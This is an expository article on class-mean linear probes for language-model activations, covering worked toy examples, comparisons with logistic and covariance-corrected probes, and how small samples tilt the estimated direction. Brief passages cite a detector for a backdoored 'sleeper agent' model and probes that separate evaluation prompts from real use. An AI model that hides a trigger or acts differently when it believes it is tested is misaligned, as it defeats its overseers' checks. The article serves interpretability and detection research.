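# Class-mean directions as linear probes: estimation error, small samples and what the results show about a model

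## What a class-mean probe is and what it is used to claim

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers at each of its layers. A class-mean probe is a simple way to read a yes-or-no property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request. The researcher averages the numbers over examples that have the property, averages them over examples that lack it, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction, and a new example is scored by how far it lies along that direction. Researchers also call the method difference-in-means, mean-difference or diffMean. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, called it mass-mean probing and used it to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

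People look inside models because the output can leave out what they want to know. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a sentence that quotes a toxic message from a harassment report. The model may continue it with the harmless word "removed", which doesn't show whether anything inside the model marked the quotation as toxic.

### Activations and labelled examples

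A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of $d$ numbers called the activation. Most work on probes uses activations from the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as a running total to which each layer adds its output.

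A model produces one of these activation vectors for each token position at each layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the smaller with 43 layers and $d = 4{,}096$ and the larger with 61 layers and $d = 7{,}168$. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 6,100 activation vectors in the larger model.

A probe normally takes a single vector per prompt, so researchers have to choose a layer and a position. The last token is a common choice because each position in these models can draw only on the text up to that point, and only the last can draw on the whole prompt. The other usual option, as Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, is to average over the tokens of a response. Marks and Tegmark took activations from LLaMA-2-13B at layer 15, over the punctuation mark that ends each statement. They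 had first swapped activations between prompts and found a group of positions there that affected whether the model output "TRUE" or "FALSE".

A labelled example is a text marked yes or no for the property. Once the layer and position are fixed, each text gives one labelled activation, and the probe is calculated from these activations.

### A probe worked by hand

This example uses a model with three numbers per activation and eight labelled examples, four positive and four negative. The steps below the table produce its last column.

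| Example | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | (5, 1, 2) | 15 − 2 = 13 |
| Positive 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Positive 3 | (4, 0, 1) | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| Positive 4 | (4, 1, 1) | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| Negative 1 | (1, 2, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Negative 2 | (2, 0, 3) | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Negative 3 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Negative 4 | (1, 1, 2) | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The positive activations add up to (16, 4, 4), so their mean is $\mu_+ = (4, 1, 1)$. The negative ones add up to (4, 4, 8), with mean $\mu_- = (1, 1, 2)$. Subtracting gives the class-mean direction:

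$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_- = (3, 0, -1).$$

The score of an activation $x$ is the dot product $w \cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Here it equals three times the first coordinate minus the third. The second coordinate drops out because the two classes have the same average on it.

The cut-off is the score of the point halfway between the two means. That point is (2.5, 1, 1.5), and its score is 7.5 − 1.5 = 6, so the probe classifies any activation scoring above 6 as positive. A new activation (3, 2, 1) scores 9 − 1 = 8, which puts it in the positive class. It is also closer to the positive mean, at a squared distance of 2, than to the negative mean, at a squared distance of 6. A class-mean probe with its threshold at the midpoint always assigns an activation to the nearer class mean.

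Published versions differ in small ways. Many researchers divide $w$ by its length, which rescales every score but doesn't change the ranking. Marks and Tegmark subtract the overall mean from the data first and then cut at zero, which is the same as the midpoint rule when the two classes are equally large. Others write their examples in matched pairs and average the within-pair differences. For the examples in the table, this also gives (3, 0, −1), because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing can help control for other differences between the texts, because two prompts that differ in a few words share everything else.

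In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used only 16 pairs of prompts to compute a class-mean direction intended to separate ordinary use of a model from testing. The pairs came from earlier work. One prompt in each pair has wording like "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer, they averaged the 16 differences between the paired last-token activations and scaled the result to length one. They did this for six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

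Subtracting averages may not find anything useful. The reason to expect it to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, so that an activation's dot product with that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list representations that it fits badly.

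### Measures of success and agreement

Suppose we test the probe on eight new activations. The two positives score 8 and 5, and the six negatives score 7, 4, 3, 2, 0 and −1.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. With the cut at 6, the probe gets one positive and five negatives right, so its accuracy is 6/8, or 75%. A rule that always outputs "negative" also gets 75%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates of the two classes. For the probe these are 1/2 and 5/6, which gives 67%, while the rule that always outputs "negative" gets 50%. One outcome was also rare in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which studied prompts where the system's instructions conflict with the user's. The model followed the system in only a tenth of trials. The paper cuts its data down to equal numbers of each outcome and reports balanced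 accuracy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe ranks eleven of the twelve pairs above correctly (the positive at 5 scores below the negative at 7), which gives an AUROC of 11/12, or 0.92. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 4.5 would raise accuracy to 7/8 but would not change the AUROC. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that negatives tend to score higher than positives. Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, and values below 0.5 at several layers of some models. Ribeiro and colleagues use a similar measure, pairwise accuracy, which compares only correct and incorrect programs written for the same task.

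All three measures describe a probe on a whole set of examples, but a probe score applies to a single prompt, as Palit and colleagues point out.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. If we split the toy data in half, examples 1 and 2 of each class give the direction (2.5, 0.5, −1), and examples 3 and 4 give (3.5, −0.5, −1). Their cosine is 9.5/10.06, or 0.94. This measure is called split-half agreement. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compute it over 100 random splits in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. They keep all the texts on one topic in the same half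 so that a shared topic cannot inflate the agreement.

What counts as a large cosine depends on the number of dimensions, because two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so a cosine of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied a model with 2,304 dimensions, where the typical size is 0.02.

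The last quantity is within-class covariance, which records how activations scatter around their own class mean. Subtract from each activation the mean of its class. For every pair of coordinates, multiply the two deviations and average the products over all examples. In the toy data the products for coordinates 1 and 3 add up to 3, and 3/8 = 0.375: even among examples with the same label, those two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The full table is

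$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.25 & 0.375 \\ -0.25 & 0.5 & -0.375 \\ 0.375 & -0.375 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The class-mean direction does not use the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A related estimator, the covariance-corrected probe, multiplies the direction by the inverse of $\Sigma$. This requires estimating the distinct entries of $\Sigma$, of which there are six in the toy example and about 8.4 million at $d = 4{,}096$.

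### Few labels, many dimensions

The class-mean direction is appealing mostly because it is simple. Marks and Tegmark call it "optimization-free", and *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) contrasts this "training-free" probe with fitted ones such as logistic regression. It has no loss function to minimise and no penalty to tune. Its sign is automatically correct, since positive examples score higher on average, whereas a direction from principal component analysis can point either way and has to be checked against labels. Scoring a new text takes one dot product with an activation that the model computes anyway.

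Using little compute matters more than it would in a single experiment, because researchers typically train probes across many layers, concepts and models, as Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *RAPTOR*. They also want the direction to be stable, because many researchers then use it for steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations while it runs and seeing whether the output changes.

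A class-mean probe can be computed from as few as one example of each class. This is convenient because labelled examples are usually scarce relative to the number of dimensions in an activation. Gao and colleagues describe the typical case as one where the dimension is comparable to or larger than the number of labelled examples. Galeone and colleagues had 50 questions about invented entities and 50 about real ones, with activations of 2,304 dimensions, and Heidari and colleagues had 32 prompts.

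The mismatch arises because the model's designers set $d$, which runs to thousands, while somebody has to find or write each example. To compare sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba, Said and colleagues had native speakers write pleased and annoyed messages, which produced 100 pairs per language. Ribeiro and colleagues took programs from HumanEval, a benchmark with only 164 problems. Labelling takes less work when a program can do it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues automatically checked whether models followed instructions such as "respond in JSON", ran 114,800 prompts per model and had enough data to fit a probe on 5,000 balanced examples.

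When there are more dimensions than examples, a probe's accuracy on the examples used to build it means very little. Unless the points are arranged in some special way, a linear rule can separate them perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Careful studies therefore hold out data for testing. Ribeiro and colleagues use three separate sets of tasks, one to compute the direction, one to choose the layer and one to measure the accuracy they report.

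### Four claims

Suppose the probe does well on the data set aside. Researchers then draw conclusions of quite different strength from it:

1. The property is decodable: a probe can predict it from activations on examples that played no part in building the probe.
2. The property lies along this particular direction, and a new sample of examples would lead back to nearly the same one.
3. The direction stands for the intended concept, and not for something else that differed between the two sets of examples.
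4. The model uses what lies along the direction when it computes its output.

The claim that a property can be decoded is modest, but sometimes it is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The direction came from a few question-and-answer pairs, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and answered no. It picked out the triggered prompts with an AUROC of over 99%, which is enough for an alarm. A property that a linear probe misses may still be present, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it and how complex a decoder it takes.

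The claim that the property lies along $w$ is stronger, because other directions may separate the classes equally well. In the toy data, the direction (1, −1, −2) gives the positives scores from 0 to 2 and the negatives scores from −5 to −3. It separates all eight examples correctly, yet it is about 50 degrees away from the class-mean direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues similarly suggested that their detector succeeded because the triggered and untriggered activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

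A perfectly reproducible direction can still be mislabelled, because nothing in the subtraction specifies truth, danger or sentiment. If the four positive texts in the table were all true and also all short, $w$ would be (3, 0, −1) whether we called it a truth direction or a length direction. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the difference of means combines every property that systematically differs between the classes into one vector. Marks and Tegmark, who used only simple and uncontroversial statements, say that they cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

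The claim that a model uses a property concerns what happens after the layer being probed. An activation can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still decode it. Barez and colleagues therefore accept a probe as evidence that a property is encoded but not, on its own, as evidence that the model uses it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same distinction. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention that removes or increases the component along the direction and measures the effect on the model's behavior.

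## What the class-mean direction estimates, compared with other linear probes

In the toy data, two directions 50 degrees apart both separated the classes perfectly, which is unsurprising with only eight examples. With unlimited examples from the same source, every average and covariance would be exact, and the class-mean direction would equal the population direction. Even then, the other common kinds of linear probe would generally point in different directions, because each optimises a different quantity.

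Researchers use several of these methods to find a direction for a concept, which those who study image models call a concept activation vector. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that the original software fits this vector by default with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes. The software also offers logistic regression, and a later tool uses the difference of means.

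### Four formulas

Write $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ for the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ for the within-class covariance matrix, and assume for now that $\Sigma$ is the same in both classes. The class-mean direction and the covariance-corrected probe are

$$w_{\text{mean}} = \delta, \qquad w_{\text{corr}} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The logistic probe has no formula of this kind. Logistic regression models the probability that an example is positive as $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$ and chooses the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

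$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-t(w \cdot x + b)}\right)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $t$ is $+1$ for positive examples and $-1$ for negative ones. The first term is large when the model gives the correct labels low probability. The second is the penalty on the size of the weights, and setting $\lambda = 0$ switches it off.

The fourth method needs matched pairs. Each pair gives a difference $D = x_+ - x_-$, and the first principal component is the unit vector along which these differences vary most:

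$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \; v^\top \mathrm{Cov}(D)\, v.$$

Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean of its inputs first. Here the inputs are the paired differences and their mean is $\delta$, so this step removes the vector that the class-mean method uses as its direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which every pair differs by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly, while the principal component is undefined because the differences have no variance.

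*EasySteer* (2025) presents a software library for steering, which includes a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint instead. This leaves $D/2$ and $-D/2$ for each pair, which keeps $\delta$ in the calculation. The result is the top eigenvector of $\mathrm{Cov}(D) + \delta\delta^\top$.

Paired data can also be used to estimate other directions. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, divide each difference by its length before adding them up. The result points in a different direction from $\delta$ if long differences tend to point a different way from short ones. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) instead finds the direction that maximizes the ratio of the average within-pair difference in score to the standard deviation of those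 differences. That amounts to replacing $\Sigma$ with $\mathrm{Cov}(D)$ in the corrected probe. On simulated pairs, the ratio rose only from 3.27, for the logistic and corrected directions, to 3.34. The ratio also measures how well a direction separates a text from its partner, but a probe usually has to score a text that has no partner.

### When the logistic and corrected directions coincide

Suppose that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means and the same $\Sigma$. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the shares of positive and negative examples. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an activation $x$ is positive are

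$$\log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-} - \tfrac12 (x-\mu_+)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_+) + \tfrac12 (x-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_-).$$

When we multiply this out, the term $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. This leaves

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + c,$$

where $c$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $x$. The log-odds are therefore linear in $x$, which is the form that logistic regression assumes. With unlimited data and no penalty, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities, so the logistic weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The two probes coincide. The class shares only affect $c$, and so only the threshold.

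Marks and Tegmark use whitening to prove that the directions match. Whitening multiplies every activation by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so that within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In these coordinates the corrected probe is the class-mean direction, so any difference between the two probes in the original coordinates comes from the shape of the scatter within each class.

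If the two classes have different covariances, the quadratic terms no longer cancel, so the best boundary is curved. The logistic and corrected probes are generally different straight approximations to it.

The logistic probe's direction also depends on the penalty $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights are close to zero, where the loss falls fastest in the direction $\pi_+\pi_-\delta$. The solution is then approximately $w = \pi_+\pi_-\delta/\lambda$, a small multiple of the class-mean direction. Raising $\lambda$ from zero therefore moves the probe from $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ toward $\delta$, and a published "logistic probe" could be close to either direction.

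Logistic and class-mean directions can be close in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines between them, averaged over layers. For compassion, the cosine was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the 0.80 to greater overlap between the two classes in Qwen. In the Gaussian model, overlap alone would not lower the cosine, because multiplying $\Sigma$ by a constant greater than 1 increases the overlap without changing the direction of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The scatter also has to be elongated at an angle to $\delta$, unless the penalty or sampling noise accounts for the difference.

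### A two-dimensional example

Take two equally common Gaussian classes with means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so that $\delta = (2, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5.56 \\ -4.44 \end{pmatrix}.$$

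The corrected direction, scaled to length one, is $(0.78, -0.62)$. Its cosine with the class-mean direction is 0.78, so the angle between them is 39 degrees.

With the threshold at the midpoint, the accuracy of any direction $w$ that scores positives higher on average is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The fraction is half the gap between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. It is 1 for the class-mean direction, giving an accuracy of 84%, and 1.67 for the corrected direction, giving 95%. The correction cuts the error rate from 16% to 5%.

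All of the gain comes from the second coordinate, which has the same distribution in both classes and so does no better than guessing on its own. Its weight is 80% as large as the weight on the first coordinate. The second coordinate helps because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. When the second coordinate is one unit above its average, the first is on average 0.8 above the mean of its class. The score $x_1 - 0.8x_2$ subtracts this predictable part. The gap between the class means is still 2, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.6. The weights $(1, -0.8)$ are the corrected direction, up to scale.

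The activation $(-0.2, -1.5)$ lies slightly closer to the negative mean, so the class-mean probe classifies it as negative. But the second coordinate is very low, which suggests that shared noise has lowered the first one too. Correcting for this gives a score of $-0.2 + 1.2 = 1$ and log-odds of 5.56, or odds of about 260 to 1 in favor of positive.

The principal components depend on how the researcher pairs positive and negative examples. If the pairing is random, $\mathrm{Cov}(D) = 2\Sigma$ and the methods compare as follows.

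| Method | Direction | Angle from $\delta$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean direction | (1, 0) | 0° | 84% |
| Covariance-corrected probe, or logistic probe without a penalty | (0.78, −0.62) | 39° clockwise | 95% |
| Principal component of differences, mean subtracted | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° anticlockwise | 70% |
| Principal component of differences, mean kept | (0.94, 0.33) | 19° anticlockwise | 78% |

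The principal components tilt towards the direction of greatest scatter, and the corrected probe tilts away from it. When pairs are well matched, the two members share most of their noise, which cancels in $D$, so the version of PCA that keeps the mean moves back towards $\delta$.

Probes based on principal components have had mixed results in practice. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) tested one on activations from Llama-3.1-8B in *Aggregate and conquer*. On a benchmark of hallucinated answers, it scored 77% and logistic regression scored 93%. When they applied the directions to a more general set of hallucinations, it scored 80% and logistic regression scored 71%.

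### Two features that are not at right angles

The corrected direction is the one to use for classifying new examples from the same source. Marks and Tegmark argue that a direction of this type can still be a poor estimate of the direction along which a model represents truth. They imagine a model that represents truth along a direction $\theta_t$ and another feature $f$ along a direction $\theta_f$ that is not orthogonal to $\theta_t$. The statements in the data vary in $f$ independently of whether they are true.

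For simplicity, they assume that a linear rule can separate the classes perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Because $\theta_f$ has a component along $\theta_t$, variation in $f$ moves statements towards or away from the boundary. Tilting the boundary reduces this interference, so the fitted direction turns away from $\theta_t$. The difference of means stays along $\theta_t$ because $f$ has the same average among true and false statements and cancels in the subtraction.

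The two-dimensional example has this structure, although its classes overlap. Its covariance matrix splits into

$$\Sigma = 0.2\, I + 1.6\, uu^\top, \qquad u = (0.71, 0.71).$$

We can read this as truth along $(1, 0)$, a second feature with variance 1.6 along $u$, and a little noise, equal in all directions. With both probe directions scaled to length one, a one-unit rise in the second feature changes the class-mean score by 0.71 and the corrected score by only 0.11. A one-unit rise in truth changes the class-mean score by 1 and the corrected score by 0.78. The corrected probe loses about a fifth of its response to truth but removes most of the interference. This makes it a better classifier, but it points 39 degrees away from the truth direction.

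If the second feature lay along $(0, 1)$, at right angles to truth, both methods would return $(1, 0)$. Marks and Tegmark suggest that overlapping directions may be typical of language models. They cite the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. In that case, the features can't all be at right angles to one another.

### Patterns and filters

Neuroimaging researchers had already encountered this problem in brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus interference, for instance from the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the interference. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The second channel's weight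 is as large in magnitude as the first's, even though the second channel contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could therefore operate in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights $(1, -1)$ a filter. A filter $w$ extracts an estimate of the signal from the measurements, $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$. A pattern $a$ describes the reverse relation, how the signal appears in the measurements:

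$$x = a s + \text{noise}.$$

In the heartbeat example the pattern is $(1, 0)$. A good filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and you can't separate these two effects by looking at its weights.

The class-mean direction is a pattern, which describes how the activation varies with the label, whereas the corrected and logistic probes are filters, which predict the label from the activation. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows this by predicting the activation from the label. For a yes-or-no label, the least-squares solution is exactly $\mu_+ - \mu_-$.

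Multiplying one coordinate by $\gamma$ multiplies the corresponding entry of the class-mean direction by $\gamma$, but divides that entry of an unpenalised logistic probe by $\gamma$. Changing the units can therefore increase or decrease the angle between the two directions without changing the information in the data.

Haufe and colleagues give a formula for turning a filter into a pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)}.$$

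Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the activations with the classes pooled, which for equally common classes is $\Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. In the two-dimensional example, the filter $(1, -0.8)$ gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of the score is also 1.36, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, which is the class-mean direction. But the formula returns the pattern of whatever the filter extracts, and an imperfect filter also extracts some noise. If we use the class-mean direction as the filter, we get $(1, 0.4)$, which is 22 degrees from the correct pattern.

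Scoring activations with the class-mean direction loses accuracy in the example because that direction is a pattern, and a filter would do better. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that pattern and filter coincide only when the covariance is isotropic, meaning equal in every direction. Isotropy is needed for them to coincide for every concept, but for a single concept it is enough that $\delta$ lies along a principal axis of the scatter, since $\Sigma^{-1}$ then only rescales it.

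Fel and colleagues place the methods on a single scale. For a unit vector $v$, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between the score $v \cdot x$ and the label, and let $V(v)$ be the variance of the score over all examples. They maximise

$$R^2(v)\, V(v)^\gamma.$$

At $\gamma = 0$, only the correlation matters, and the solution is the corrected direction. At $\gamma = 1$, with equally common classes, the solution is the class-mean direction. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches the first principal component of the activations. In the two-dimensional example, the class-mean direction has $R^2 = 0.50$ and $V = 2$, and the corrected direction has $R^2 = 0.74$ and $V = 0.83$, so the class-mean direction has the larger product $R^2V$ (1.0 compared with 0.61).

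They tried the whole range on an image classifier trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs whose background always matched the type of bird. During training they penalised the classifier for using the background, along one direction at a time. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The corrected direction gave the lowest accuracy, 61 to 63%, and accuracy levelled off at its highest for $\gamma$ between 1 and 2.

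This fits the idea that the pattern is the direction along which the model represents the background. But Fel and colleagues estimated the directions from only 512 images, and each activation has 384 numbers. An inverse covariance matrix of that size is unreliable when estimated from so few images, so sampling error may explain part of the corrected direction's poor result.

### When the mean difference equals the feature's direction

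Both arguments for the class-mean direction depend on an assumption about the data. Write an activation as

$$x = s\,\theta_t + f\,\theta_f + \varepsilon,$$

where $s$ is the strength of the intended feature, $f$ the strength of another one and $\varepsilon$ everything else. Taking averages in each class and subtracting gives

$$\delta = \Delta s\,\theta_t + \Delta f\,\theta_f + \Delta\varepsilon,$$

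where $\Delta$ stands for the difference between the two class averages. The class-mean direction equals $\theta_t$ if $\Delta s$ is positive and the last two terms are zero. Fel and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the direction, as in a balanced set of contrasting examples. Equal averages are enough. The other feature can vary more widely in one class than in the other without moving $\delta$ at all.

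Now let the second feature in the example be two units higher, on average, among the positives. The mean difference becomes

$$\delta = (2, 0) + 2 \times (0.71, 0.71) = (3.41, 1.41).$$

The class-mean direction, $(3.41, 1.41)$, is 22.5 degrees from both the truth direction and the direction of the second feature, so it is an equally good guess at either. The covariance correction doesn't solve this problem, because it gives $(0.87, -0.50)$, which is 30 degrees from the truth direction on the other side. Converting that filter to a pattern gives $(3.41, 1.41)$ again, up to scale.

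Testing on new examples from the same source doesn't reveal the problem either. The class-mean probe's accuracy on them rises from 84% to 93%, because the second feature now helps to predict the label. Collecting more of the same data can't help, because we assumed unlimited data from the start.

A researcher can sometimes make the unwanted term cancel. Marks and Tegmark consider a "close association" feature, which would be strong for a pair like Beijing and China. It would be higher in true statements than in false ones when the template is "The city of Beijing is in China", and lower in true statements when the template uses "is not in". Pooling equal numbers of statements from the two templates could bring $\Delta f$ close to zero. This requires the researcher to suspect the feature first, and the feature's effect to be about equally strong in the two templates.

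The equation also assumes that truth moves every activation along the same $\theta_t$. If it moves statements about cities by $(2, 1)$ and statements about numbers by $(2, -1)$, the class-mean direction for an equal mixture is $(2, 0)$, which is correct for neither group. A mixture with more statements about cities would give a different direction.

Pahde and colleagues tested the estimators on image models, using concepts they controlled in the images. They added time stamps to photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped parts of computer-generated birds. They computed the reference direction from pairs of images with and without the change. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, the class-mean direction was closer to the reference than the weights of a support vector machine, but the support vector machine separated the classes better.

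The theory predicts this result, although the reference is a change in activations between images, which the class-mean direction also measures. The experiment shows that averaging over unmatched images can recover the effect of adding the concept. The experiment was possible because a time stamp can be added to a photograph without altering the rest of it. But making a false sentence true requires changing its words, which usually changes other properties of the sentence too.

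## How far a small sample tilts the direction

In a finite sample, each class average differs from its population mean by a random error, and the class-mean direction includes both errors. The error in each coordinate may be small, but an activation has thousands of coordinates, and together their errors can form a vector longer than the real difference between the classes.

### Noise in a difference of averages

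The class-mean direction $\hat w$, computed from $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, differs from the population direction $\delta$ by the sampling error $e = \hat w - \delta$. We assume for now that the examples are independent draws from their class.

Averaging $n_+$ examples divides the variance of each coordinate by $n_+$. The squared length of an error is the sum of the squared errors in all $d$ coordinates. For the positive mean, its expected value is therefore the total variance of the class divided by $n_+$. The total variance is the sum of the diagonal entries of the class's covariance matrix $\Sigma_+$, known as the trace and written $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)$. The negative mean has an error of the same kind. Independent errors don't cancel when we subtract one mean from the other, so the two terms add:

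$$\eta^2 = \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)}{n_+} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)}{n_-}.$$

If every coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared length of the error in the difference of class means is $d\sigma^2(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)$. *SMI* (2026), a paper on numerical representations of medical concepts, derives this case and shows that the length of the error hardly varies from sample to sample when $d$ is large, because the squared length is a sum of thousands of independent squared errors whose fluctuations average out.

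The cosine between $\hat w$ and $\delta$ depends on two quantities:

$$\hat w \cdot \delta = \|\delta\|^2 + e\cdot\delta, \qquad \|\hat w\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + 2\,e\cdot\delta + \|e\|^2.$$

The term $e\cdot\delta$ averages zero. When the noise spreads over thousands of directions, only a tiny part of it lies along $\delta$, so we can drop this term and replace $\|e\|^2$ by its expected value:

$$\cos(\hat w, \delta) \approx \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{\|\delta\|^2 + \eta^2}}.$$

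The true difference and the noise are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the estimate is the long side.

With $n$ examples in each class and the same total variance $T$ in both, the formula simplifies to

$$\cos(\hat w, \delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + n_0/n}}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{2T}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of examples per class at which the noise vector is as long as the true difference between the class means. With $n_0$ examples per class, the estimated direction is 45 degrees off the true one (cosine 0.71).

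### An example with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose $d = 4{,}096$, every coordinate has variance 1 and the true difference has length 4. The class means are then four standard deviations apart, which is a very clear separation. The total variance is 4,096, so $n_0 = 8{,}192/16 = 512$.

| Examples per class | Noise length | Estimated length | Cosine with $\delta$ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 0.30 | 73° |
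| 500 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 45° |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.95 | 18° |

With 50 examples per class, the error in each coordinate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/50} = 0.2$. If the true difference is spread evenly over the coordinates, it is $4/64 \approx 0.06$ in each. The typical error in a coordinate is therefore about three times the true difference there, and we can detect the direction only by adding up 4,096 coordinates.

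A cosine of 0.30 between the estimated and true directions is far above chance, since two random directions in this space have a cosine of about 0.016. An estimate this far off can still classify better than guessing. Solving the formula for the number of examples per class gives $n = n_0 c^2/(1-c^2)$ for a target cosine $c$. A cosine of 0.9 takes about 2,200 examples and a cosine of 0.99 about 25,000.

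The tilt is almost the same size every time. In nine samples out of ten, the cosine with $\delta$ would fall between about 0.28 and 0.32. But each sample tilts the estimate a different way, so estimates from separate samples align even less with each other than with $\delta$. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about comparing estimated directions. In the example here, two independent samples of 50 per class would give directions with a cosine of only 0.09.

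When the classes have different sizes, the smaller one limits how accurate the direction can be. Suppose we keep the 50 positives and collect 5,000 negatives. The positives still contribute $4{,}096/50 = 82$ to the squared noise, while the negatives contribute less than 1. The cosine rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and adding more negatives would barely raise it further.

### The estimate is too long

Noise also makes the estimated vector longer. Because $e\cdot\delta$ averages zero,

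$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat w\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \eta^2.$$

In the example, the estimate from 50 examples per class is more than three times as long as the true difference. If the two classes had the same distribution, the estimate would still be about 12.8 long. A long class-mean vector is therefore poor evidence that the classes differ.

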